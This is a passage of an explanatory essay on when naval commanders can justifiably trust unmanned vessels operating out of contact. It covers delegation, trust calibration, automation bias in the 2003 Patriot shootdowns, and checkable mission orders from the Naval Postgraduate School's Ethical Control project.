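# Operator trust in unmanned military systems: legal, ethical, safety and security requirements

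## What a commanding officer delegates to an unmanned vehicle

An unmanned vehicle is an aircraft, vessel or ground vehicle with no person aboard, whether someone steers it remotely or it acts by itself. Armed forces use such vehicles to search, carry supplies, clear mines and sometimes attack. The problem of operator trust is how to determine when the people who send out a vehicle have good grounds to rely on it. This problem is most acute at sea, where a vehicle can spend days out of sight and reach. The ship's commanding officer, who has authority over the ship and responsibility for what it does, is still responsible for the vehicle during that time.

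Suppose a frigate sends an unmanned surface vessel over the horizon to watch a strait for three days. The vessel has a patrol area, a list of ship types to look for, a strip of foreign territorial water to avoid, and a time and place to rejoin the frigate. The frigate will keep radio silence to hide its position, so the commanding officer expects to lose contact within hours and hear little until the rendezvous, and may learn from the news if the vessel hits a fishing boat on the second night.

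Navies were close to this by late 2026. In October the US Navy's acting secretary announced the first deployment of a sizeable unmanned surface vessel with a carrier strike group (Vincent, 2026, *US Navy deploys unmanned maritime drone to support carrier strike group*). The Navy did not name the vessel, but *US Navy deploys USV with Carrier Strike Group for first time* (Naval Today, 2026) identifies it as Seahawk, which the defence company Leidos built to run for months without a crew. Leidos says another of its vessels had operated autonomously for more than 2,000 nautical miles from Hawaii to California (Ocean News, *Sea Hunter and Seahawk Hit Milestones at RIMPAC*).

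### What passes to the machine and what stays

The commanding officer first delegates navigation. For three days the vessel sets its own course and speed within its area and keeps clear of other traffic. The officer also delegates sensing, since software now classifies each radar echo as a tanker, a trawler or a wave. The delegation of reporting is easier to overlook. A vessel ordered to stay silent unless it finds something important has to apply some test of importance, so the officer has also delegated the decision about what they are told.

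A commanding officer may also delegate the use of force, which US policy treats separately. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Unarmed platforms fall outside the directive, but their reports can still lead to a strike. Matthew Corbett, a US Army officer writing for the Modern War Institute in 2025, imagined a reconnaissance drone that loses its link, finds an enemy system on its target list and flies back until it can pass on the coordinates. Corbett grants that although the drone never fires, its report probably leads to a lethal strike by another unit. An unarmed vessel in the strait could likewise prompt a strike on a ship it had misidentified.

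A commanding officer remains responsible for what he or she delegates to an unmanned vehicle. Under the US Navy's regulations, in the Code of Federal Regulations, a commanding officer's responsibility is "absolute" unless a competent authority relieves the officer of it, and delegating to subordinates does not reduce it. The drafters presumably had human subordinates in mind, but it would be odd if delegating to a machine reduced the officer's responsibility when delegating to a lieutenant does not.

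In US Navy doctrine, quoted in McGeehan's *Unmanned Mission Command, Pt. 1*, a commander commands by deciding what must be done and controls by monitoring and influencing the action. Joey Gagnard, in The Cipher Brief's *A Path to Understanding Autonomy in Defense Technology*, argues that autonomy lets a commander delegate control while keeping command and all responsibility for the mission. That is broadly right, but the responsibility is harder to meet without control, because officers ordinarily meet it mostly by asking for reports, correcting courses and calling units back, which are all forms of control. When an unmanned vessel is out of contact, the officer has to do nearly all the commanding before launch.

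### Three modes of control

Autonomy is the ability to choose and carry out actions towards a set task without a person directing each step, though definitions vary widely. According to *Trusted autonomous systems in defence* (Krause, 2021), the UK Ministry of Defence defines an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding high-level intent and direction", but this does not specify what would count as understanding in a machine. *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (Frizell and Weir, 2024) limits the term to machines that handle a complete task, adapt to changes around them and use past experience in later decisions, and calls simpler machines automated. By this definition, a vessel that avoids traffic by fixed rules is not autonomous, although once it is over the horizon its commander faces the same difficulty as the commander of an autonomous one.

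Krause treats autonomy as a matter of degree and distinguishes how well a machine can operate alone from how much it is permitted to decide. Allowing a capable machine few decisions wastes its abilities, and letting a weak one decide a great deal encourages people to trust it too much.

What a commanding officer delegates depends largely on how much contact remains with the vehicle. Under remote control, a person steers the vehicle over a continuous data link, as with the US Navy's ScanEagle and Fire Scout aircraft. Under supervised autonomy, the vehicle steers itself, but an operator, the person who tasks and watches it on the commander's behalf, can step in. In autonomy without contact, the vehicle steers itself and nobody can step in because vehicle and operator cannot exchange messages, a state known as lost link. A single trip may include all three, with a sailor remotely piloting the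 vessel out of harbour, an operator supervising it to the horizon, and no contact after that.

Official autonomy scales do not mark the point where contact between a vehicle and its operators ends. In *Certifying for Operate Safely*, Baker and Balfour set out the four degrees of autonomy used by the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping: a ship with automated processes and decision support, a remotely controlled ship with seafarers aboard, a remotely controlled ship without them, and a fully autonomous ship. The last category covers both a ship with a working satellite link and one that has been silent for two days. People also routinely conflate the terms for semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

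Supervision is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, since people are bad at taking over suddenly from a machine they have only been watching. But it is a safeguard, and several things at sea remove it. The researchers behind the Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems*, a US Navy project on unmanned maritime vehicles, name harsh surroundings, distance from the commander and long time on station. Distance in the Pacific can mean 5,000 nautical miles, the figure that the US chief of naval operations used when he warned against assuming that methods from Ukraine would transfer, as quoted in Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?*

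An officer's orders can gradually become outdated during a long mission. If the officer writes them on Monday, by Wednesday a fishing fleet may have moved into the strait, salt may have fouled a camera, and a ceasefire may have changed what the officer would want the vessel to do.

An enemy can jam the communications link to the vehicle, and the officer's own side may choose not to use it. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Meaningful Human Command* that depending on a continuous, high-bandwidth link gives an adversary a target. Better radios can extend the link's range, but they don't help when the officer's side has decided to stay silent. Shephard raises the worse possibility that the controlling ship is lost, which may leave no one for the vehicle to contact.

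### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system when something is at stake and the outcome is uncertain. Hepworth and colleagues instead define it as confidence in a system's reliability in its intended use. Intended use matters because an officer who trusts a vessel to watch a strait in calm weather has no reason yet to trust it to escort a tanker through a gale.

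A vehicle's trustworthiness is the set of qualities that would justify relying on it for a given task. Reliance is what the officer does, in this case sending the vessel and leaving the strait otherwise unwatched. An officer with no other ship to send may rely on a vessel without trusting it much, and a sound vessel can sit in its cradle because its operators will not use it. A navy should want calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the system can do in the current conditions. People who trust the machine too much miss its errors, while those who trust it too little leave its abilities unused and add to their own work.

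The people involved also need different evidence. An engineer needs evidence that the hull, engines, sensors and software meet their specification, and that the emergency stop works as reliably as the design requires. An operator needs to know what the vehicle is doing now, what it will do next and what its limits are. The commanding officer must decide whether to send this vessel, with these orders, into that strait this week, which is a narrower and harder question.

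British certification includes a version of this division. Baker and Balfour describe a safety argument in two halves. The Ministry of Defence's technical authority for ships shows that a vessel is "safe to operate", and the Royal Navy shows that its people will "operate safely". This division caused problems when the navy sought certification to run APAC24, a small boat with an added autonomy package, by remote control with nobody aboard. Showing that the boat would keep away from swimmers and yachts had been the navy's responsibility, but certifiers now asked the engineers to do it. Baker and Balfour object that engineers can supply a dependable emergency stop but cannot answer for where and when the navy chooses to run the boat. They work on the engineering side of British naval programmes, so they have an interest in saying this, but the objection seems sound. As software takes over seamanship,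 somebody has to specify who must show that the software does it safely.

The commanding officer can check little of this directly and does not read the code. Krause notes that trust in a system depends partly on trust in those who invented, own and issue it. A commanding officer about to launch a vessel relies heavily on that trust.

### Mission command

Under mission command, a commander states a purpose and some limits and leaves the method to a trusted subordinate. Hepworth and colleagues trace the doctrine to the Prussian army of about 150 years ago (*Auftragstaktik*), and NATO now treats it as its overarching philosophy of command. The doctrine centres on the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose, method and desired end state. The subordinate works from this statement when the plan collapses and nobody can ask for new orders.

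Distance once forced navies to let commanders at sea act on their own judgement. McGeehan quotes Rear Admiral Caspar Goodrich, who complained that the submarine telegraph cable had turned a commander on a distant station into "a damned errand boy at the end of a telegraph wire". McGeehan worries that senior officers have come to prefer detailed control after recent wars in which communications were constant. Such officers will find it hard not to intervene when an unmanned vehicle is operating on its own.

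Hepworth and colleagues reproduce an assessment, from work by Bunker in 2020, of whether each principle of mission command can apply to a machine. The answer for mutual trust is no. A commander can gain confidence in how a machine behaves, but trust between officers runs both ways and grows out of shared experience. Shared understanding, intent, orders and initiative get a "yes and no", depending on how complicated the mission is. Competence and the acceptance of risk both get a yes. The yes for risk seems generous, because although software can estimate the chance of a collision and compare it with a threshold, a person chose that threshold and will have to answer for it.

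The larger difficulty is the limits that nobody writes down. A lieutenant ordered to shadow a warship through the strait does not need to be told not to follow it into a foreign harbour. McGeehan accepts that an autonomous vehicle is only as good as its algorithms when its instructions don't cover a situation. He cites as a warning the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs that followed preset criteria misread the market and briefly wiped out $1 trillion in value. A machine therefore needs written limits where people would rely on common sense. Baker and Balfour found that certification authorities likewise put far more weight on what an unmanned vessel will not do than they would for a crewed ship. A vehicle's mission orders consist of its tasks, limits and permissions, and each limit is called a constraint.

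Hepworth and colleagues would still build on the doctrine. They want armed forces to give up the ideal of "meaningful human control", which they take to mean direct oversight with the power to intervene, in favour of "meaningful human command", under which the machine acts alone within the commander's intent. They argue that close control loses the advantages of autonomy and fails when the communications link fails. Their account describes the vessel in the strait accurately, but it does not show that the officer is entitled to send it. Mission command permits delegation to a subordinate who has earned trust, usually over years of training and service, and trust in a vehicle has to be established some other way.

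### Six assurances

Before launching the vessel, the officer needs to be sure of six things.

1. The vehicle does what it was ordered to do. It reaches the strait, watches for the right ships, reports what the orders tell it to report and turns up at the rendezvous. Faithful execution of badly written orders does not count, so the orders themselves need checking.

2. The vehicle does not do what it was forbidden to do. This is a separate demand, because a vessel could complete its whole patrol by cutting through foreign waters. It is also harder to establish: one good run shows that the vessel can do the job, but no single run shows that it will never cross the line. The Naval Postgraduate School's researchers pair this assurance with obedience to orders, and they propose to support both by checking the structure and meaning of mission orders.

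3. The vehicle fails safely. Engines stop, cameras fog and links drop, and the vessel needs a tolerable response to each. What is tolerable depends on the place, since stopping in open water and stopping in a shipping lane are very different acts.

4. An enemy cannot easily take the vehicle over or fool it. Baker and Balfour report that certification calls for evidence that an unmanned vessel can keep intruders out of its systems, prevent a hostile takeover and become harmless if a takeover cannot be reversed. An enemy who feeds the vessel a false position may not need to break in at all. "Easily" is the honest word here, as no vessel at sea is proof against everything.

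5. The vehicle is lawful to use for this task. It must follow the COLREGs, the 1972 international rules by which vessels avoid collisions, and respect limits on where a warship's equipment may go. If it carries weapons, the law of armed conflict restricts whom and what it may attack, and how.

6. It is clear who answers for the vehicle. NATO's principles for military AI, as quoted in The Cove, an Australian Army publication, call for "clear human responsibility". Hepworth and colleagues maintain that a chain of human decisions always leads to a deployment, so responsibility never disappears. Perhaps so, but a chain can exist and still be hard to follow. If the vessel hits the fishing boat, an inquiry will want to know who wrote the orders, who loaded the chart, who certified the software and what the officer knew at launch.

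These demands can conflict. On APAC24, the automation shuts down if the connection fails, which is reasonable in a small trial area. Under the same rule, the vessel in the strait would stop whenever an enemy jammed its link, and the enemy could then tow it away.

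## How trust in a machine forms and how it goes wrong

An officer about to send the vessel to the strait already trusts it to some degree, with or without good reason. How much may depend on a manufacturer's briefing, a colleague's story or a bad experience with an earlier version. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) sets out the model of how trust forms that many later researchers use. It reviews studies of how people rely on one another and on automatic systems in factories, aircraft and ships.

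### From information to reliance

Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, distinct from belief, intention and reliance. Beliefs about the machine produce trust, trust helps to form an intention to rely on it, and the intention leads to reliance if nothing prevents it. For example, an officer can believe that the vessel held its course in nine trials, trust it and intend to send it, but still leave it aboard because the crane has broken.

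The beliefs rest on information about the machine's performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the machine does, including its record of reliability. For the vessel in the strait, a log of earlier patrols is evidence of this. Process is how the machine works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Here the evidence could be an explanation of how the software tells a trawler from a tanker and how rain affects this. Purpose is why the designers built the machine and whether the present task falls within what they intended. If the officer learns that they designed the vessel for open ocean and never considered a strait full of fishing boats, that should lower the officer's trust even if the log shows no failures.

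People also use one kind of information to fill gaps in another, for example by inferring from a log with no faults that the algorithms must be sound. Trust that rests on a single basis tends to be fragile. Trust between people often starts with predictable behaviour and only later becomes faith, but trust in machines can develop in the reverse order. Lee and See cite an experiment by Muir and Moray in which operators who had read a description of an automatic system's purpose had a high level of faith in it from the start. A ship's company that receives a new vehicle with a brochure and a week's training is in a similar position.

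People base their trust in a machine only partly on careful reasoning. They also judge it by category and reputation, such as a known builder or a naval certificate, and react emotionally when it meets or violates their expectations. Lee and See think that emotion influences reasoning more than the reverse. They also describe an experiment on hearsay, in which false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but gossip that the alarms were more accurate than they were cancelled this effect.

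Whether trust leads to reliance depends on factors such as workload, perceived risk, the effort of switching the machine on and the operator's confidence in their own skill. Operators who trust themselves more than the machine tend to steer by hand. In a study of a car navigation aid, errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one. A navigator would probably give up on a faulty vehicle sooner in home waters than off an unfamiliar coast.

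Relying on a machine then produces new information about it, which changes trust again. A crew that never uses a vehicle learns little about it, so its distrust persists. This problem is worst with machines that act, such as an automatic pump controller, because nobody can watch them work without handing over control. A crew that trusts a vehicle highly may check it less often, miss its occasional faults and come to trust it even more. Two officers who begin with almost the same opinion of a machine can therefore end up with very different ones if only one of them tries it.

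When the link is lost, the officer on the frigate gets almost none of this feedback. The officer learns nothing for three days, then sees only whether the vessel returns and what it recorded. If the vessel strayed into foreign waters on the second night, and neither its log nor anyone ashore recorded it, its return on time will still increase the officer's trust.

Trust also changes slowly. Lee and Moray studied operators of a simulated pasteurisation plant and found that a fault lowered trust over a period of time, and that trust took time to recover after the fault had gone. A first-order differential equation fits this pattern. In its simplest form,

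dT/dt = (P − T)/τ,

where T is the person's trust, P is the level of trust that the machine's present performance would support, and τ is a time constant. If performance drops suddenly and stays down, trust closes about 63% of the gap after one time constant and 86% after two. Lee and Moray's time-series model accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in how operators relied on the automation. That is a good fit, though it comes from a simplified plant in a laboratory, where an operator sees far more of the machine in an hour than a commanding officer may see in a month.

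Trust tends to depend on a machine's worst behaviour, and early failures can reduce it lastingly even when reliability later improves. A small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large constant error, presumably because operators could correct for the constant one. For example, it is easier to correct for a vessel that always reports its position 200 metres too far north than for one whose reported position occasionally jumps by 50 metres. Estimates of the reliability below which trust collapses range from 60% to 90%, so there is probably no general figure.

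### Calibration, overtrust and undertrust

Trust can be poorly calibrated in two ways. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the machine's abilities, and it leads to misuse, meaning reliance on the machine where it is not warranted. Undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is trust that falls short of those abilities, and it leads to disuse. Lee and See illustrate overtrust with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene after the automated navigation system failed. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Their example of undertrust is a group of paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and lost their benefits.

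An officer's trust can be well calibrated on average even if the officer misjudges particular machines. Suppose half the vehicles in a squadron complete 95% of their tasks and the other half complete 65%. An officer who expects 80% from every vehicle has the squadron's average right but misjudges each vehicle. Lee and See use the term "resolution" for the ability to distinguish such differences. They add "specificity", the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function or moment. An officer with specific trust might rely on a vessel's steering but not its ship recognition, and might trust its camera on Monday but not on Wednesday, after two days of salt spray.

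The little evidence that Lee and See report suggests that sceptical operators may be more prone to overtrust than trusting ones. In a study by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while those who scored low detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine, but this needs more study, and a navy should not select its operators on this basis.

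### When the risk is worth taking

Calibrated trust gives the officer a realistic chance of success, but the officer still has to decide whether that chance is good enough. A simple rule from decision theory helps. Let p be the chance of success, B the benefit of success and C the cost of failure, both compared with not sending the vehicle at all. The expected gain from sending it is

pB − (1 − p)C,

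which is positive only when

p > C/(B + C).

An officer is deciding whether to send a cheap boat to scout an empty bay. If a useful report is worth 10 units and losing the boat is a loss of 2, the officer should send it whenever the chance of a useful report is above 2/12, or about 17%. A one-in-five chance is therefore enough.

Now suppose a successful patrol of the crowded strait is also worth 10 units, but failure means a collision with a fishing boat and a loss of 990 units. The threshold is 990/1,000, or 99%. Sending a vessel with a 95% chance of getting through without a collision has an expected loss of 40 units. If the loss from a collision doubles, the threshold rises to about 99.5%, and the officer can tolerate only about one failure in 200 patrols instead of one in 100.

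The rule also shows when bad calibration matters. Suppose the vessel's real chance of success is 95% in both places and the officer believes it is 99.5%. The mistake makes no difference in the bay, where both figures are far above the threshold. In the strait the threshold lies between the two figures, so the officer sends a vessel that should have stayed aboard. *The More You Know* (Kraus, 2019) treats the absence of both misuse and disuse as a sign of calibrated trust. That holds only if the tasks are demanding enough to expose an error, since an officer who badly misjudges the vessel but uses it only to scout empty bays may never make a bad decision.

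Counting only two outcomes is a simplification, because a vessel can also return safely with nothing to report. Not sending the vessel may also be the wrong baseline. If the officer would otherwise send a crewed boat through the same traffic, B and C should measure the difference between sending the vessel and sending the boat. Some harms should not be weighed against benefits at all, since no benefit makes an unlawful attack acceptable. Showing that a vessel meets a threshold of 99% also takes much more evidence than showing that it meets one of 17%, which is a problem for testing.

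### Where sailors and soldiers hold back

Seafarers trust the automation they already have far more than the increased autonomy they expect. Aalberg's *Increased autonomy of maritime transport* reports a 2023 survey aboard Norwegian ships. On a scale from 1 to 5, trust in existing shipboard systems averaged 4.08 among 2,016 bridge officers, while trust in increased autonomy averaged 2.19 among nearly 7,000 seafarers of all kinds.

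The two scores come from different groups who answered different questions. One group answered questions about whether people could rely on the systems aboard, and the other about whether self-driving vessels and more automation would make seafaring safer. A captain might be willing to rely on an autonomous ship and still doubt that it would be safer than a good crew. But a gap of almost two points on a five-point scale is hard to explain by wording alone.

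Professional pride may explain a little of officers' distrust of autonomy. *Pride and mistrust?* (Aalberg, 2024) used a regression on the answers of 2,016 officers and found that those more committed to their profession trusted autonomy less. The effect was strongest among younger officers. Each additional point of commitment went with a 21% lower score for trust in autonomy, but the model explained little of the overall variation. Commitment also averaged 4.67 out of 5, so the sample had few uncommitted officers for comparison.

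The officers' own explanations are more practical. *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* (Norwegian SciTech News, 2026) reports that an analysis of written answers from captains and mates found twelve reasons for low confidence, with technical safety a central worry. Aalberg's list of topics from the 1,009 written answers includes harsh weather, maintenance, hacking, local knowledge and how easily a person can take manual control. Most of these are reasonable concerns about a vessel with nobody aboard.

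Soldiers on the ground have shown a similar preference, although the evidence is disputed. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, describe Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia MacDonald's survey of the controllers who direct air strikes in support of ground troops. The controllers tended to prefer crewed aircraft to drones. Schneider and MacDonald attributed this to a belief that a pilot who shared the danger had more "skin in the game" and would perform better, though there was no evidence that such pilots did. Other military personnel, including Cory Anderson, disputed the findings, saying that troops in the field were learning to trust remotely piloted aircraft.

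Both sides may be right, because a survey can find a real preference among controllers in general even if those who regularly work with drones lose it. Showing that the preference was undertrust would require comparing how well the two kinds of aircraft actually supported troops in similar fights, which a survey of opinions cannot do. The drones also had remote human pilots, so the dispute is at least as much about trust in a distant person as about trust in a machine, and it is of little use for judging trust in a vessel that steers itself.

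Experiments on forecasting give clearer evidence of undertrust. Horowitz and colleagues cite work by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in which participants preferred human forecasters even after watching an algorithm do better. They also lost confidence faster when an algorithm made a mistake than when a person did.

### Automation bias and the Patriot shootdowns

Once people believe that a system works, they may instead trust it too much. Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine, even against evidence that it is wrong. Horowitz and colleagues describe flight-simulator experiments in which participants had very good but imperfect automated aids. Participants made errors of omission, missing problems that the aid did not flag, and errors of commission, following the aid when their training suggested that the aircraft might be at risk.

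According to Lee and See, people whose only task was to watch an automatic system caught almost all of its failures, while people who had other work at the same time missed many more. Parasuraman and colleagues repeated the work with experienced pilots and with rare faults, to check whether inexperienced participants or unrealistically frequent faults explained the result, and it held. People noticed substantially more failures after doing the monitoring by hand for ten minutes. An operator on a frigate who supervises an unmanned vessel along with two radios and a chart is working under the conditions in which people missed more failures.

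The best-known military case comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. People had the final decision on whether to fire in both cases. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* recounts that the system identified the Tornado as an Iraqi missile that homes in on radars. The crew believed the missile was coming for them and fired on the system's recommendation, killing both men aboard the jet.

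Army investigators found that automation bias had contributed and was common throughout the Patriot force. Horowitz and colleagues quote the investigators' description of a culture of "trusting the system without question". On this reading, the human decision to fire was a weak safeguard because the operator had only the machine's output to go on and was not in the habit of doubting it.

Other sources give different causes. The British eventually attributed the loss of the Tornado to a fault in the equipment that identifies an aircraft as friendly, according to The National Interest's *Fact*. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of four military accidents, traces the computer's malfunction to the distance between the Army's users and the contractors who wrote the software. It accepts that people made errors but argues that a better organisational culture in the Army would not have prevented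 the malfunction. CNAS's *Patriot Wars*, a 2017 report by the Army psychologist John Hawley, describes a mix of human and machine failures.

These explanations are compatible, because an aircraft that does not identify itself, software that misclassifies it as a missile and a crew that accepts the classification can all contribute to the same accident. They differ over what would have prevented it. The threshold rule suggests that a more sceptical attitude would not have been enough. Suppose the crew weighed five lives at the battery against two in an aircraft. Firing would then make sense if the chance of a real missile was above 2/7, or about 29%, so a crew could doubt the classification a good deal and still fire. The crew needed another source of information and the time to use it.

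Lynch, Banks and colleagues, in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, cite a review of 68 US military drone accidents between 2011 and 2014. The review classed 38% of the causal factors as unsafe acts, and 53% of those as errors of judgement and decision. They warn that an investigation should start with human error and still find out why the decision made sense at the time.

Overtrust by Patriot crews also damaged allied aircrews' trust in the system. After the shootdowns, aircrews became noticeably more anxious inside its range. When its radar locked onto them, some dropped decoys, manoeuvred hard and called for help to get the lock broken off.

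Requiring a person to approve every action the machine takes can also be dangerous. In *Trust in the Machine*, Montgomery (2019), a US Navy commander, imagines a US destroyer in the South China Sea whose captain has set its automatic defences to wait for permission. By the time the crew sounds the alarm, it has less than five seconds before the missiles hit. The scene was invented to make an argument, so it is not evidence of how often this would happen, but it does show that the risk of waiting for permission grows as the time to decide gets shorter.

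### Signals from the vehicle

A vehicle's own messages can raise or lower an operator's trust in it. Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you … that it's going to be all right*, calls such signals "assurances". He uses the word more broadly than the commanding officer's six assurances do, to cover any property or behaviour of a machine that affects a user's trust. In his example, an unmanned ground vehicle must leave a road network while a pursuer hunts it. The operator does not know in detail how the vehicle makes decisions, but can approve its plan, pass it information or tell it to be more cautious. The vehicle can transmit its estimated chance of escape, or a warning that the mission is not going as expected.

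A stated chance of success is useful if it is calibrated, meaning that over many patrols for which the vessel displayed 90%, about nine in ten should succeed. The officer could then compare the figure with the threshold, and 90% would be ample for the empty bay but too low for the strait. If the vessel displays 99.5% but succeeds 95% of the time, the display creates the overtrust that makes the strait dangerous.

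A vessel's calculated confidence in its plan can be wrong for the same reason that the plan is wrong. A vessel with a false position will calculate a bad route, and may use the same position to calculate high confidence in that route. Horowitz and colleagues note that deliberately misleading data can make a neural network, the kind of software behind much image recognition, misidentify its input with high confidence. Confident phrasing can also mislead operators, by winning their trust without any improvement in the vessel. Lee and See report that people respond to a program's phrasing much as they respond to a person's manner, so advice beginning "You should definitely" appeals to dominant users.

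When the vessel reports that the plan is failing, the officer's trust in that patrol ought to fall. But trust in the vessel may grow over time, because the officer learns that it reports trouble. Too many false reports would undo that gain, because people respond more slowly to a system that often raises false alarms.

Silence is harder to interpret. Lee and See distinguish systems that signal when something is wrong from systems that signal when all is well, where the absence of a signal is the warning. A vessel ordered to stay quiet unless it finds something is the first kind, and its silence may mean that the strait is empty, the radio is broken or the vessel is wrecked. Suppose there is a 10% chance of serious trouble on the patrol, and the vessel could report it half the time. After a silent patrol, the chance that something has gone wrong is still about 5.3%. If the vessel could report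 trouble 90% of the time, that chance would be about 1.1%. If an enemy is jamming the link completely, the officer learns nothing about the patrol from silence.

Operators say they want more explanation than this. For *Trust your MUM*, Schmitz and Braun (2025) interviewed 21 potential operators of a large autonomous underwater vehicle, drawn from civilian fields such as marine research and offshore energy. One imagined the vehicle presenting its plan for the day, the weather and why the plan should succeed. Others asked for backup systems, clear emergency procedures and a manufacturer they could reach by phone. Schmitz and Braun acknowledge that the sample was small and unrepresentative, but they found that people were more willing to hand over control when they kept a sense of personal agency, even if they had no real ability to intervene. This should worry designers, because an abort button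 would then reassure an officer whose command could no longer reach the vessel. The control panel should at least show clearly when the link is lost.

### What questionnaires miss

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people how far they agree with statements such as "I can rely on the automated shipboard systems". They can also observe how often people hand over control, how closely they check the machine and how soon they take over. The two methods can give different results because trust is an attitude, and people's reliance on a machine doesn't always match it. Lee and See cite experiments in which people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but then rejected the automated aids more often.

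The Norwegian research contains a similar contrast. Officers expressed little confidence in autonomy, but seafarers on highly automated car ferries had high trust in the automatic crossing and docking systems, and sometimes relied on them too much. Aalberg's team spent nine days aboard the ferries and interviewed 31 seafarers. The crews had built up this trust through use, judging the system by whether it did what they would have done. When a ferry approached the dock, an alarm signalled the navigator to take over, as company procedure required. In fog, some crews deliberately ignored the alarm. The system then made an emergency stop and held the ferry in place, which gave them time to look around before docking. Aalberg leaves open whether this was skilful adaptation or a drift into unsafe habits, but a trust rating from 1 to 5 would not have revealed the practice in either case.

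The Maritime Unmanned System Trust Game compares what people say builds trust with what they consider when they make decisions. Francesca de Rosa and Christopher Strode developed it at NATO's maritime research centre in Italy, with a focus on hunting submarines. *Exploring Trust in Unmanned Systems with the Maritime Unmanned System Trust Game* (de Rosa and Strode, 2022) describes three table-top exercises over eight months. The players were military personnel and civilians with experience of maritime operations and autonomy, though the paper does not give their number. Before playing, they ranked the factors that matter for trust by sorting cards. They then chose crewed, unmanned or mixed forces as the threat in a scenario grew, and recorded what had influenced each choice.

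Both groups ranked reliability and failure rate highest. Civilians put predictability third and transparency tenth, while military players put them thirteenth and fourteenth and gave more weight to the user's competence and experience. The low rankings fit poorly with Montgomery's view that trust depends on whether people find a machine's actions predictable, transparent and traceable. The military players also ranked workload very low, which is surprising given the experiments on people who monitor a machine while doing other jobs.

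During play, endurance and the user's awareness of the situation influenced decisions the most. Failure rate, which had ranked near the top, played only a small part, and predictability and transparency again had little influence. Players tended to send mixed forces of crewed and unmanned vessels.

One explanation is that people do not know what drives their own decisions. Another is that the ranking and the game measured different things. A player can think that reliability matters most for trust in general and still choose a vessel for its endurance because the mission lasts three days. The results do not show which explanation is right, and without the number of players it is hard to say how well either ranking would apply to another group of officers.

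For a vessel out of contact, most of the useful behavioural evidence of an officer's trust comes before launch, because nobody can count how often the officer intervenes during the patrol. A researcher could record how large an area the officer assigns, how long the vessel may stay away and whether a crewed ship waits nearby. An officer who rates the vessel highly but keeps it within radio range has shown less trust than the rating suggests, unless a superior ordered the short range.

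## Mission orders a machine can execute and a commander can check

An officer who will be out of contact with a vessel for three days has to put almost everything the vessel needs into its orders before launch. The Ethical Control project at the US Naval Postgraduate School has developed a way to write such orders so that people can check them first. The school says the project aims to give commanders confidence that offboard systems, meaning unmanned vehicles that work away from their ship, "will do what they are told to do" and will not do what they are forbidden to do. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020) gives the fullest account of the method. Raytheon, a missile manufacturer, funded that work and employed one of its three authors.

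"Ethical" here means only that people write limits into the vehicle's orders and its software checks those limits during the mission. The vehicle makes no moral judgements. A limit may concern weapons or set a minimum distance from a shipping lane.

The method grew out of the school's tests in the mid-1990s of Phoenix, an autonomous submarine about six feet long. Its designers assumed that the software would have to reason like a submarine's captain, so they built it to work out what to do from rules and facts. Phoenix performed well at sea, but the researchers concluded that nobody could prove, in general, that this kind of reasoning was correct for a given mission. For its successor, Aries, they used a fixed list of steps in which each possible outcome of a step leads to a stated next step. They could then check every outcome and confirm that the mission did what they intended.

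Each step on Aries ended in success or failure. The researchers later added constraints for a vehicle to check during a mission, and they needed a third outcome, called an exception. It mainly covers cases where the vehicle has broken a constraint or is about to break one.

### Writing the orders

The first of the method's three steps is to write orders that both people and machines can read. Brutzman and colleagues use the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language, whose fixed vocabulary of goals, such as search, rendezvous and patrol, stays close to ordinary naval terms. Software can convert the same orders into the command languages of many different vehicles, so nobody has to write a separate version of the orders the officer approves.

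Orders for the vessel in the strait might look like this:

| Goal | After success | After failure | After an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sail to the patrol area | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Goal 4 |
| 2. Watch for listed ships until Thursday 06:00 | Goal 3 | Goal 3 | Goal 4 |
| 3. Sail to the rendezvous | Wait for recovery | Stop and switch on a beacon | Goal 4 |
| 4. Withdraw to open water | Hold and await orders | Stop and switch on a beacon | Stop and switch on a beacon |

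Two constraints apply to all four goals. The vessel must stay at least 2 nautical miles outside foreign territorial water, and it must be able to determine its own position to within 200 metres.

If the vessel reaches the strait and its camera fails on the second night, goal 2 fails and the vessel leaves early for the rendezvous. If a current instead carries it towards the 2-mile limit, goal 2 ends in an exception and the vessel withdraws to open water. Without the exception outcome, the officer would have had to order the same response to a broken camera and an imminent intrusion into foreign waters.

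A planner can easily leave out a branch, and the project's default rules for missing branches are risky. *Ethical Control Mission Diagrams* (Brutzman and McGhee, 2019) presents the project's missions as flow charts with these rules. If the planner gives no failure branch, failure leads to the same next goal as success. A vessel that never reached the strait would therefore start its watch wherever it was. If the planner gives no exception branch, the vehicle follows the mission's general exception, or the failure branch if there is no general exception. If the failure branch, exception branch and general exception are all missing, a vehicle about to break a constraint would go on to its next goal as if it had succeeded. It would be safer to reject any orders with a missing branch.

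### Checking the logic

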